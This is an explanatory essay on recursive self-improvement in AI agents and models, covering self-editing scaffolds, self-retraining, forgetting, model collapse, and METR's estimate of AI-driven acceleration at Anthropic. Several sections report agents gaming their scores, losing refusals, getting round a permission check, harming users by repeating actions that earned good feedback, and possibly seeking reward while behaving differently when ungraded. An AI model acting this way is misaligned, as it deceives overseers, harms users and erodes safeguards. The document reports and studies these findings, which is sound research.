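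After 100 rounds, the median score on unseen papers had risen from 0.0 to 0.710, above the 0.630 scored by a human-designed reviewing program. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. During evolution, the agents only had to make the robot walk forwards. In the final test, they had to write a reward function that would raise the robot's body as high as possible, and the evolved agents almost always wrote one that made it jump.

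The original Darwin machine had a median score of 0.0 on both jobs. When the researchers rewrote its fixed procedure to suit each job, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher than this customised version, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they at least matched what people achieved by adapting the procedure by hand.

### Measuring the ability to improve

A series of better agents doesn't prove that a system has become better at producing improvements, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out. The hyperagent researchers therefore defined a separate measure, *improvement@k*. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and may produce up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed. The researchers choose the best new agent by its score on a validation set and then calculate

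improvement@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A

If A scores 0.20 and the chosen agent scores 0.55 after 50 attempts, M has an improvement@50 of 0.35. On an unfamiliar job, this score almost directly measures how general the learning is.

The unfamiliar task was grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score was the share of grades that matched an expert's. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on tasks involving papers and robots, choosing those whose descendants had improved the most in the fewest steps. They transferred either the whole hyperagent or only one of its parts. When they transferred only one part, they took the other from the original agent.

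| What the researchers transferred | Median improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Both, from the customised Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |

The transferred hyperagents at first scored 0.0 at grading, like the original agent, but within 50 rounds they had produced graders that scored 0.630. Nearly all of the gain came from the meta agent. The customised Darwin machine had also become good at reviewing papers and designing rewards, but its agents were no better than the original at learning to grade.

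This is close to what Pei Wang told Philip to expect. The hyperagents' behaviour had adapted to two jobs and didn't help with a third, but they could still learn the third. Their ability to learn had grown, which is more than Wang claimed.

The researchers attribute the transfer to features that would help with almost any job. The meta agents had written code to record every version's scores and show whether they were rising, and they also kept notes. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, version 64 was better balanced, and a new version should combine the two. According to another, version 66 had overcorrected and was accepting 94 per cent of papers.

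### Weaknesses in the grading test

The initial scores of 0.0 make the improvement look larger than it was. The agents scored zero because they didn't give their answers in the required format, and their language model may already have been fairly good at grading. Part of the rise to 0.630 therefore came from learning to use the format, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

Another experiment avoided this problem by giving a transferred meta agent a grading program that already worked. After 200 rounds, the program's test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. The gains were modest, and the researchers didn't report how the original meta agent would have done from the same starting point.

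Paper review and mathematics grading are also similar, since in both an agent reads a technical document and gives a verdict that should match a human's. A meta agent that had learned to write checklists for reviewers could therefore do much the same for graders. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the customised Darwin machine had practised on the same papers and gained nothing from it. Still, learning to play an unfamiliar game or plan a chemical synthesis would be a harder test.

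Each median also comes from just five runs, and the wide interval for transferring only the task agent suggests that some runs did well without an improved meta agent.

The evidence that improvements compound is weaker still. The researchers let the transferred hyperagents evolve on grading for 200 rounds, this time with an editable meta agent. They reached 0.640, while hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have helped the hyperagents learn faster, but there is no good evidence that it helped them reach a higher level.

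In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change the tests or the rule for choosing parents, so people supplied the fixed outer procedure that Wang's claim depends on. A hyperagent that could rewrite its own tests might make them easier, much as Eurisko's heuristic earned a high rating in an easier way.

### When a good score predicts poor descendants

In the grading test, doing a job and improving at it turned out to be separate abilities. They can also be separate within programming, although the Darwin machine was designed on the assumption that they go together. Wenyi Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the family trees that the Darwin machine produced, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.41, depending on the benchmark and the weighting.

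The weak link has plausible explanations. An agent might improve how it analyses its failures, which would help all its descendants without raising its own present score. Another might gain a few points through a tangled change that makes its code harder to edit.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates a clade's promise as

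tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 18, 20 and 22. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 33, 34 and 35. Although A scores higher than B, the Huxley machine would usually develop B's line further, because B's clade (B and its descendants) succeeded in 126 of 240 attempts and A's in 90. Harris's lineage exponent similarly rates a program by its descendants. To test the clade-based estimate fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the results most directly tied to the outcome it had to predict. The estimate's correlation with later success was between 0.51 and 0.87.

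The Huxley machine produced only slightly better agents than the Darwin machine. Both started at 40 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine 53.3, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing was larger, with the Huxley machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent scored 40.1 per cent on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a closely related benchmark, compared with 34.8 for the initial agent.

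Judging agents by clade can keep a line that is good at improving from being dropped while its scores are still low. It doesn't protect breadth in the same way, because all the descendants take the same coding tests. A line that kept getting better at those tests and worse at everything else would look as promising as one that stayed general.

### Learning from other lines

In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit responds to one failure by one agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's search method and adds two other kinds of edit. In the first, an agent compares its attempts at two different tasks and looks for a shared weakness. In the second, called *cross-lineage hybridisation*, an agent compares its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree. The first agent then works out what the other did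 better and writes its own version without copying the code.

An agent can separate a general fault from an accident by comparing tasks. Suppose it fails one task that depends on its search, editing, testing and memory tools, and another that depends on planning, memory, web access and version control. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in the memory tool. An agent that had seen only one failure would have four parts to suspect, and might add a patch that helped only with that task.

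With 200 task evaluations each, the Mendel machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9 per cent. Without hybridisation, the Mendel machine reached 74.6 per cent. This suggests that merging separate lines, which Harris's mathematical model leaves out, can matter a good deal.

Liu and colleagues then tested the Polyglot scaffolds on two other benchmarks without evolving them further. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, the original scaffold scored 16.7 per cent, the Huxley scaffold 13.3 and the Mendel scaffold 26.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the scores were 41.7, 43.3 and 55.0. The Huxley scaffold had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but it scored 3.4 points below the original on Pro and only 1.6 points above it on Multilingual.

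Both machines' scaffolds worked well with other language models, though. Liu and colleagues took scaffolds that had evolved on SWE-bench Verified with a small Qwen model and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The original scaffold scored 45.0 per cent, the Huxley scaffold 70.0 and the Mendel scaffold 75.0. A scaffold that works with many models may still be a specialist in one kind of task, so success with a new model is weak evidence of generality. Liu and colleagues caution that they could afford few repeated runs and their results may not apply to agents outside programming.

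### Improving without task tests

In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the benchmark from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, partly because selection on one benchmark may encourage agents to adapt to that benchmark and partly because testing takes a long time. Their system, ELITE, decides what to keep by reading code.

In each generation, ELITE proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each into a separate version. Simple automatic checks remove any version that doesn't run or breaks the agent's basic interfaces. A language model then reads the remaining versions, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. In one case, one version's command tool reported whether a command had failed, and another's could handle very long output. The combined agent's tool did both. The new agent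 replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks, but it doesn't attempt any benchmark tasks until evolution is over.

With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7 and 88.3 per cent, but they had also used these tasks to select their agents, so the comparison favours them. ELITE took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin machine and 16 for the Huxley machine. It also outscored both on the two benchmarks that none of the three had used. The table compares these results with the earlier transfer tests, as percentage-point gains over the original scaffold.

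| Machine | Gain on its main benchmark | Gain on other benchmarks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 30.0 (SWE-bench Verified) | 14.7 (Polyglot) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Darwin | 16.5 (Polyglot) | 4.5 (SWE-bench Verified) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Huxley | 8.2 (SWE-bench Verified) | 5.3 (unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks) | Wang and colleagues |
| Huxley | 27.1 (Polyglot) | −3.4 (SWE-bench Pro), 1.6 (SWE-bench Multilingual) | Liu and colleagues |
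| Mendel | 42.4 (Polyglot) | 10.0 (SWE-bench Pro), 13.3 (SWE-bench Multilingual) | Liu and colleagues |
| Darwin | 26.7 (SWE-bench Pro) | −0.7 (SWE-bench Verified), −1.3 (Polyglot) | Ren and colleagues |
| Huxley | 28.3 (SWE-bench Pro) | 1.3 (SWE-bench Verified), 0.7 (Polyglot) | Ren and colleagues |
| ELITE | 25.6 (SWE-bench Pro) | 9.3 (SWE-bench Verified), 5.3 (Polyglot) | Ren and colleagues |

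The largest loss in the table is 3.4 points, which could easily be chance on such small sets of tasks. Selection on one benchmark often produced gains that didn't carry over to the others, but it didn't noticeably lower scores on them. Large losses would have been surprising, since the model was frozen and the benchmarks were so closely related.

The Darwin machine's gains on SWE-bench carried over to Polyglot in 2025 but hardly at all in the 2026 comparison. One possible explanation is that the early agent had faults, such as its crude editing tool, that held it back on every task, so fixing them led to general gains. A stronger language model can work around such faults, which may leave fewer general improvements to find. No experiment has tested this explanation. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin scaffold gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot, so the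 pattern also varies between models.

### Whether the tests cause the specialisation

Ren and colleagues tested several variants of ELITE, most of them only once. The most informative variant built seven versions per generation in the same way as ELITE, but kept whichever scored best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Its final score on SWE-bench Pro was 91.7 per cent, higher than ELITE's, but it scored lower than ELITE on SWE-bench Verified (70.0 against 73.3) and Polyglot (62.0 against 69.3). This is what one would expect if selecting agents by their scores on a benchmark specialises them for it.

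But two other variants that didn't use the tests transferred less well than ELITE. In both, a language model judged the changes in the seven versions and picked one version instead of combining them. One variant scored 64.0 on Polyglot, the same as the original agent. The other scored 46.0, 18 points lower, even though test results hadn't influenced its selection. Removing the tests therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent stays general, and ELITE may transfer better as much because it combines several improvements as because it doesn't use a benchmark.

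ELITE also depends on its automatic checks. Without them, average scores fell to 59.4 on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3 on Polyglot, all below the original agent's. Even with the checks, two of the five updates accepted in one run lowered the SWE-bench Pro score, and ELITE had no way to detect the drops. An edit that removed a rarely used ability could pass the checks in the same way, and testing for such losses between generations would bring back some of the expense that ELITE avoids.

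Another option is to keep the tests but stop agents from adapting to them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve along with the agents, on the grounds that species also adapt to a changing environment. Changing tests could reward breadth, as changing goals favoured modular networks in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. But if the evaluators came to favour whatever the agents already did well, scores could keep rising while the agents became less general.

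## Experiments with models that retrain themselves

Retraining changes a language model's weights, so unlike an edit to the scaffold, it can erase what the model has learned. Many of the weights that help a model write Python also help it translate French and answer legal questions. Training on one task adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that task, regardless of what else those weights do. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989.

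### Two tasks that share a weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its error on task A is the squared distance between w and 1, and its error on task B is the squared distance between w and 3. The network has already learned A, so w starts at 1. Developers then train it on B alone, and each step moves w half of the remaining distance to 3.

| Training steps on B | w | Error on B | Error on A |
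|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

Every step that improves performance on task B worsens it on task A. Training on both tasks together would settle at w = 2, with an error of 1 on each, because no single value of w suits both.

Language models have billions of weights, which gives them more ways to fit a new task while keeping an old one. Suppose B now depends on w + v, where v is a second weight that A doesn't use, and B's error is lowest when the sum is 3. Leaving w at 1 and raising v from 0 to 2 would solve both tasks. But ordinary training on B changes the two weights equally, since raising either reduces B's error by the same amount. It stops at w = 2 and v = 1, which leaves an error of 1 on A. Spare capacity therefore reduces forgetting without preventing it, and how much a model forgets depends on which solution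 training finds.

Developers can keep a copy of the old weights, but going back to it also discards everything the model has learned since.

### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model directs its own retraining. When the model receives new input, it writes a *self-edit*, which may contain training examples, settings for the training run, or both. A standard training program carries out the self-edit and changes the model's behaviour through a small adapter. To teach the model to write better self-edits, an outer loop has it generate several, retrains a copy of the model with each, tests the copies, and trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked.

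In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to learn short passages and later answer questions about them without seeing the passages. Its self-edits were lists of statements that followed from each passage. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
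| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages in each, the model's own notes overtook those of the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to retrain itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, which tests abstract reasoning from a few examples. The share of its self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent (29 of 40), but the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

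SEAL improves the way a model learns, so these results are relevant to the generality of its learning as well as its behaviour. The model practised on single passages, but its notes were also the best when it studied 200 passages at once. However, the test passages and puzzles were the same kind it had practised on. A model that gets better at taking notes on short passages may be no better at learning to control a robot.

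Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of eight passages, retrained it after each one, and tested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed. This is unsurprising because the outer loop rewards a self-edit only for its effect on the current passage, with no penalty for reducing accuracy on the others.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such damage in the reward. *STABLE* (2025) instead adds a gate to SEAL that checks each self-edit for forgetting and blocks or scales down the ones that fail. Such a gate protects only the abilities it tests, and testing is already the slow part. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to try one self-edit, and each round of the outer loop involves 750 trial retrainings, which take about six hours on two high-end chips. Checking hundreds of unrelated abilities after each trial would take far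 longer.

SEAL also has a problem that a scaffold-editing agent largely avoids. Whether a self-edit helps depends on the model's current weights, so results from an earlier version can go out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore always had to generate and test self-edits with the current version. If a system retrained itself heavily, its knowledge of how to retrain itself might no longer apply.

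### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers mostly retrain language models in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under each method.

The researchers used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then measured abilities that the training hadn't targeted, which for the language model included common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. How much each method learns and forgets depends on its settings, so they trained dozens of models and compared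 the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the untargeted tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels of the new skill only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the amount of forgetting from how far the model's answers *on the new task* had moved:

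D = average over questions x of Σ π₀(y|x) × ln(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, π(y|x) is the retrained model's probability of giving that answer, and the sum covers all possible answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Lo and Zhao also use for growth regret.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. Both retrained models below are right 99 per cent of the time.

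| Model | Gives answer A | Gives answer B | Gives a wrong answer | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Retrained by rewarding either answer | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Retrained on examples that all use B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.33 |

Training on examples replaced a method that already worked well with the method of the person who wrote the examples. By Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, the model trained this way should also have lost much more of its other abilities.

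The researchers tested the rule on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any odd digit counted as a correct answer for an odd image, and any even digit for an even one, so many different patterns of answers were fully correct. When they trained the network further on the digits alone, D accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, compared with 71 per cent among the language models. The task was simple enough for them to work out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning a model on the output of one that had already been through reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the answers a model ends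 up giving, and reinforcement learning is one way of keeping them close to the old ones.

Reinforcement learning has this effect because the model trains on its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already sometimes gives. Unlike fine-tuning, it also discourages wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues, who found a similar gap in 2025, thought this explained the gap. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately and found that the effect came from training on the model's own answers.

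*The Path Not Taken* looks for an explanation in the weights, and argues that reinforcement learning does not change the principal weights that fine-tuning targets. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted forgetting, so the link between weight changes and forgetting remains unclear. But it may be possible to make the changes smaller. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant direction in the weight changes recovers over 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning. If the remaining changes cause much of the forgetting, developers could discard them and lose very little of that gain.

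The measure D can help developers protect breadth because they can calculate it without knowing which old abilities to test, but it doesn't show which ability has suffered. Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model partly because it can't easily teach answers the model never produces. If a model would never produce the name of a newly founded country's capital, no reward can reinforce the right answer. A self-improving system would therefore sometimes have to learn from outside examples, as SEAL does, and either accept more forgetting or guard against it in some other way.

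These experiments also cover only one round of training on one new task. If a system retrained itself a hundred times, the last version could be far from the first even if each version stayed close to the one before.

### Learning from its own output

A system that runs out of human examples may train on text that it or its predecessors wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models trained this way for several generations first stopped producing the rarer kinds of text and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this *model collapse*.

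Models can lose variety even without making mistakes. Suppose each new model learns from 100 outputs drawn at random from its predecessor and copies their proportions exactly. A kind of output that makes up 1 per cent of the total has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the sample, and once absent it never returns. Variety, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ, falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation, leaving about 37 per cent after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500. Biologists call the same process *genetic drift*, and it is one reason small populations lose variation.

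Later work suggested that collapse can be avoided. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but that the error stopped growing if developers kept the original data and added the new output to it. Human data also preserves variety in the drift example. If one training example in ten, on average, comes fresh from people, variety settles at about 95 per cent of its original level.

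The other common remedy is filtering, in which developers let the model produce many answers and train it only on those that pass a check. SEAL's outer loop also works this way. Filtering stops errors from piling up, but it can reduce variety faster than drift does. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one gives a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. If each version learns only from the previous version's correct answers, the better method's share grows exactly as a fitter type's share does under natural selection. After ten rounds, that share reaches 98 per cent and the model's accuracy has risen from 75 to nearly 90 per cent. But the model has almost stopped using the weaker method, which might be the only one that works on some problem outside the test.

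A model that retrains itself without an outside check has to rely on its own predictions. Niu and colleagues describe deployed models that learn from unlabelled data by lowering the *entropy* of their predictions, which means becoming more certain. This helps if the model's first guess is usually right, but otherwise it reinforces the mistake.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, went further and let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards. After each answer, the training program asked the model for a score from 0 to 9 and gave no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. One talked about loving the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and a third said its draft deserved full marks. Many answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong calls it a toy project,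 and the model is tiny by current standards, but this is a fairly literal case of what Philip worried about, since small accidents early in training seem to have decided what each model became.

Traits can also survive this kind of training when no one is selecting for them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) started with models that had picked up a trait from text about owls, then trained ten successive generations on only numbers. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 56 per cent in the first generation to 21 per cent in the tenth, while the untrained model never showed it in 300 answers. The trait declined more slowly in a probe of the models' internal activity than in their behaviour. Bacteria, by comparison, often permanently lose abilities they don't use. A retrained model that seems to have lost a trait may still contain traces of it, which could make a lost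 skill easier to recover or an unwanted habit harder to remove.

### Wider skills and weaker safeguards

Training in one field can also improve a model in another. Absolute Zero, a model that Andrew Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, invents coding problems and then solves them, and a computer checks the answers. It trained on no human-written problems and no mathematics, yet its average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points when it started from a general Qwen model and by 15.2 from a version specialised in code. SPIRAL, also from 2025, played simple games such as poker against itself and became better at mathematics.

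These results count against the idea that a self-improving system inevitably narrows towards whatever it practises. Coding, poker and mathematics all involve working through cases and keeping track of conditions, so practice in one may strengthen skills used in the others. Some of the gain may instead come from abilities the original model already had but rarely used, since reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Either way, the model could do more after training than before, at least in subjects where careful reasoning helps.

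Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often the Absolute Zero models avoided giving harmful answers, and found that every model they tested had become less safe. When they repeated the self-training for 200 steps and checked every ten, safety gradually declined throughout. The same process that carried gains from coding into mathematics also weakened an ability that earned no reward.

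SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by concentrating on its recent failures, changed in a similar way. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that the original model had refused and clicked on phishing sites that the original model had avoided.

These comparisons don't show that self-direction caused the loss. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model more capable and less reliable at refusing harmful requests. They also distinguish forgetting from loss of safety, because a model that has forgotten chemistry is narrower but may be no more dangerous. For Philip's question, it is best to treat refusal as one more ability that a system can lose.

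An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any retraining. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and save summaries of the strategies that had worked. The weights of its language model, a Qwen coder with 480 billion weights, never changed. When the agent was given the summaries, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Deleting the summaries should restore the original behaviour, but it would not undo what a later model had learned from training on the agent's work. Gong and colleagues describe how an agent could find a way around a permission check, save it as a reusable skill and get a high score. A model later trained on the agent's records may then inherit the shortcut in its weights.

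Shao and colleagues also found that memory can lead an agent to repeat actions that succeeded before, even when they harm the user. They gave leading models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had received. In more than 60 per cent of new cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but was bad for the people involved. After learning that reassurance got good feedback, one medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

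### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A score can rise even when the ability it's meant to measure hasn't improved. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VISIONSI*, using agents that answer questions about pictures. Only the scaffold changed, not the model's training, but the same failure could occur in any system that keeps changes based on their scores.

The agents had to answer a question about a picture and draw a box around the part that supported their answer. A program called GEPA then rewrote their instructions and kept the versions that gave more correct answers. Across three models, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the researchers blurred the pictures, 3.8 points of the gain remained, so about half didn't depend on seeing the picture clearly. For the smallest model, nearly all of the gain remained even with the heaviest blur.

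One question was what an articulated bus was made of. The original and improved agents both answered "metal", but the original drew its box roughly around the bus, while the improved agent drew its box around a bicycle. GEPA had put "metal" into the instructions as an example answer for questions about materials, and the improved agent kept giving it however blurred the picture was. Jin and colleagues call this *evidence drift*, meaning that an agent's accuracy improves while the evidence it points to gets worse.

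Their remedy changes how the program scores each version. For each question, the score is

(A + w × overlap) / 2

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overlap, between 0 and 1, compares the agent's box with a reference region that the frozen model picks out after being told the right answer. The weight w is high only if blurring the whole picture makes the model less confident of that answer and blurring the reference region alone accounts for most of the effect. Suppose w is 0.8 and two versions both answer correctly. One whose box has an overlap of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one that boxes the bicycle scores 0.5. Under the old rule they would have tied.

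Adding this score to GEPA raised its average accuracy by 8.3 points and its overlap with the true evidence by 10.8. Adding it to hyperagents raised accuracy by 12.3 points and overlap by 8.3. So checking the evidence also improved accuracy, probably because it steered the agents away from shortcuts that fail on new pictures.

The researchers could find the shortcut by reading the instructions. If retraining had stored it in the weights, they would have had only the blurred pictures as evidence.

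### What varied training selects for

If practice on one task encourages shortcuts, practice on many tasks should make them less useful. Suppose training lasts for 30 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that would have earned a reward in it. A trick works on only one task, while a general strategy works on every task but starts with a millionth of the trick's weight. If all 30 rounds use the same task, both double 30 times and the trick still has a million times the weight. With three tasks of ten rounds each, the trick doubles ten times and the general strategy 30, so they finish with about equal weight. With 30 tasks of one round each, each trick doubles once, and the general strategy finishes with more than 500 times the weight of any trick.

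Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives this kind of reasoning a mathematical framework. The framework splits the change in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning into the separate pressures that cause it, much as the Price equation does for a population. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, if the amount of computing is held fixed.

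This is encouraging for anyone who wants a self-improving system to stay general, but instead of a general skill, a model could learn to figure out what its grader rewards and supply that, which would also work everywhere. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy model, that reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. A reward-seeking model might do well on a very wide range of tests but behave differently on work that no one will grade.

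The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of training that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another, and found that later-stage models followed the grader more. In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

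## What AI companies' use of AI to build AI shows

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a scaffold and SEAL retrains a small model, both on tasks that researchers chose. AI companies work on a far larger scale, using their best models to help build the next ones. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

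Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, whose argument appears among METR's *Notes*, still infers from it that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

Engineers still direct the models and review their code, and managers still decide which models to train, on what data and with how much computing power. After a long visit to Anthropic in 2026, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there described "signs of life".

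AI companies' use of AI differs from a single AGI redesigning itself. A model at an AI company mostly works on its successor rather than on itself. Many copies share the work with people who have their own priorities, so no single system's early goals direct the work. Each time the company trains a new base model on a huge variety of text, it also gives the lineage a broad starting point, much as offspring are born without the habits their parents acquired. An AGI improving itself alone would have these protections against losing generality only if it built them.

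### When feedback speeds up growth

Better AI can speed up AI research, which produces better AI. A simple model of this feedback is

dA/dt = cAʳ

A is the ability of AI, dA/dt is how fast it grows, c is a constant, and r measures the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, it grows 2ʳ times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

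| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth continues, but doublings take longer and longer |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | A becomes infinite after about 41 months |

An r above 1 can't last, because no real quantity can grow to infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to run into limits and flatten into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

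The value of r depends on how one measures A. Researchers often use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about tenfold a year. Capability indexes that combine many benchmarks have risen roughly in a straight line over long stretches while effective compute grew exponentially, so a straight line on such an index corresponds to an r of about 1. If the line bends upward once and then straightens, c has increased. Only a line that keeps getting steeper suggests that r is above 1.

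### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR made the most thorough attempt to measure the feedback. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

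The estimate is based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Data or method | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
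| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has exactly doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

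Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

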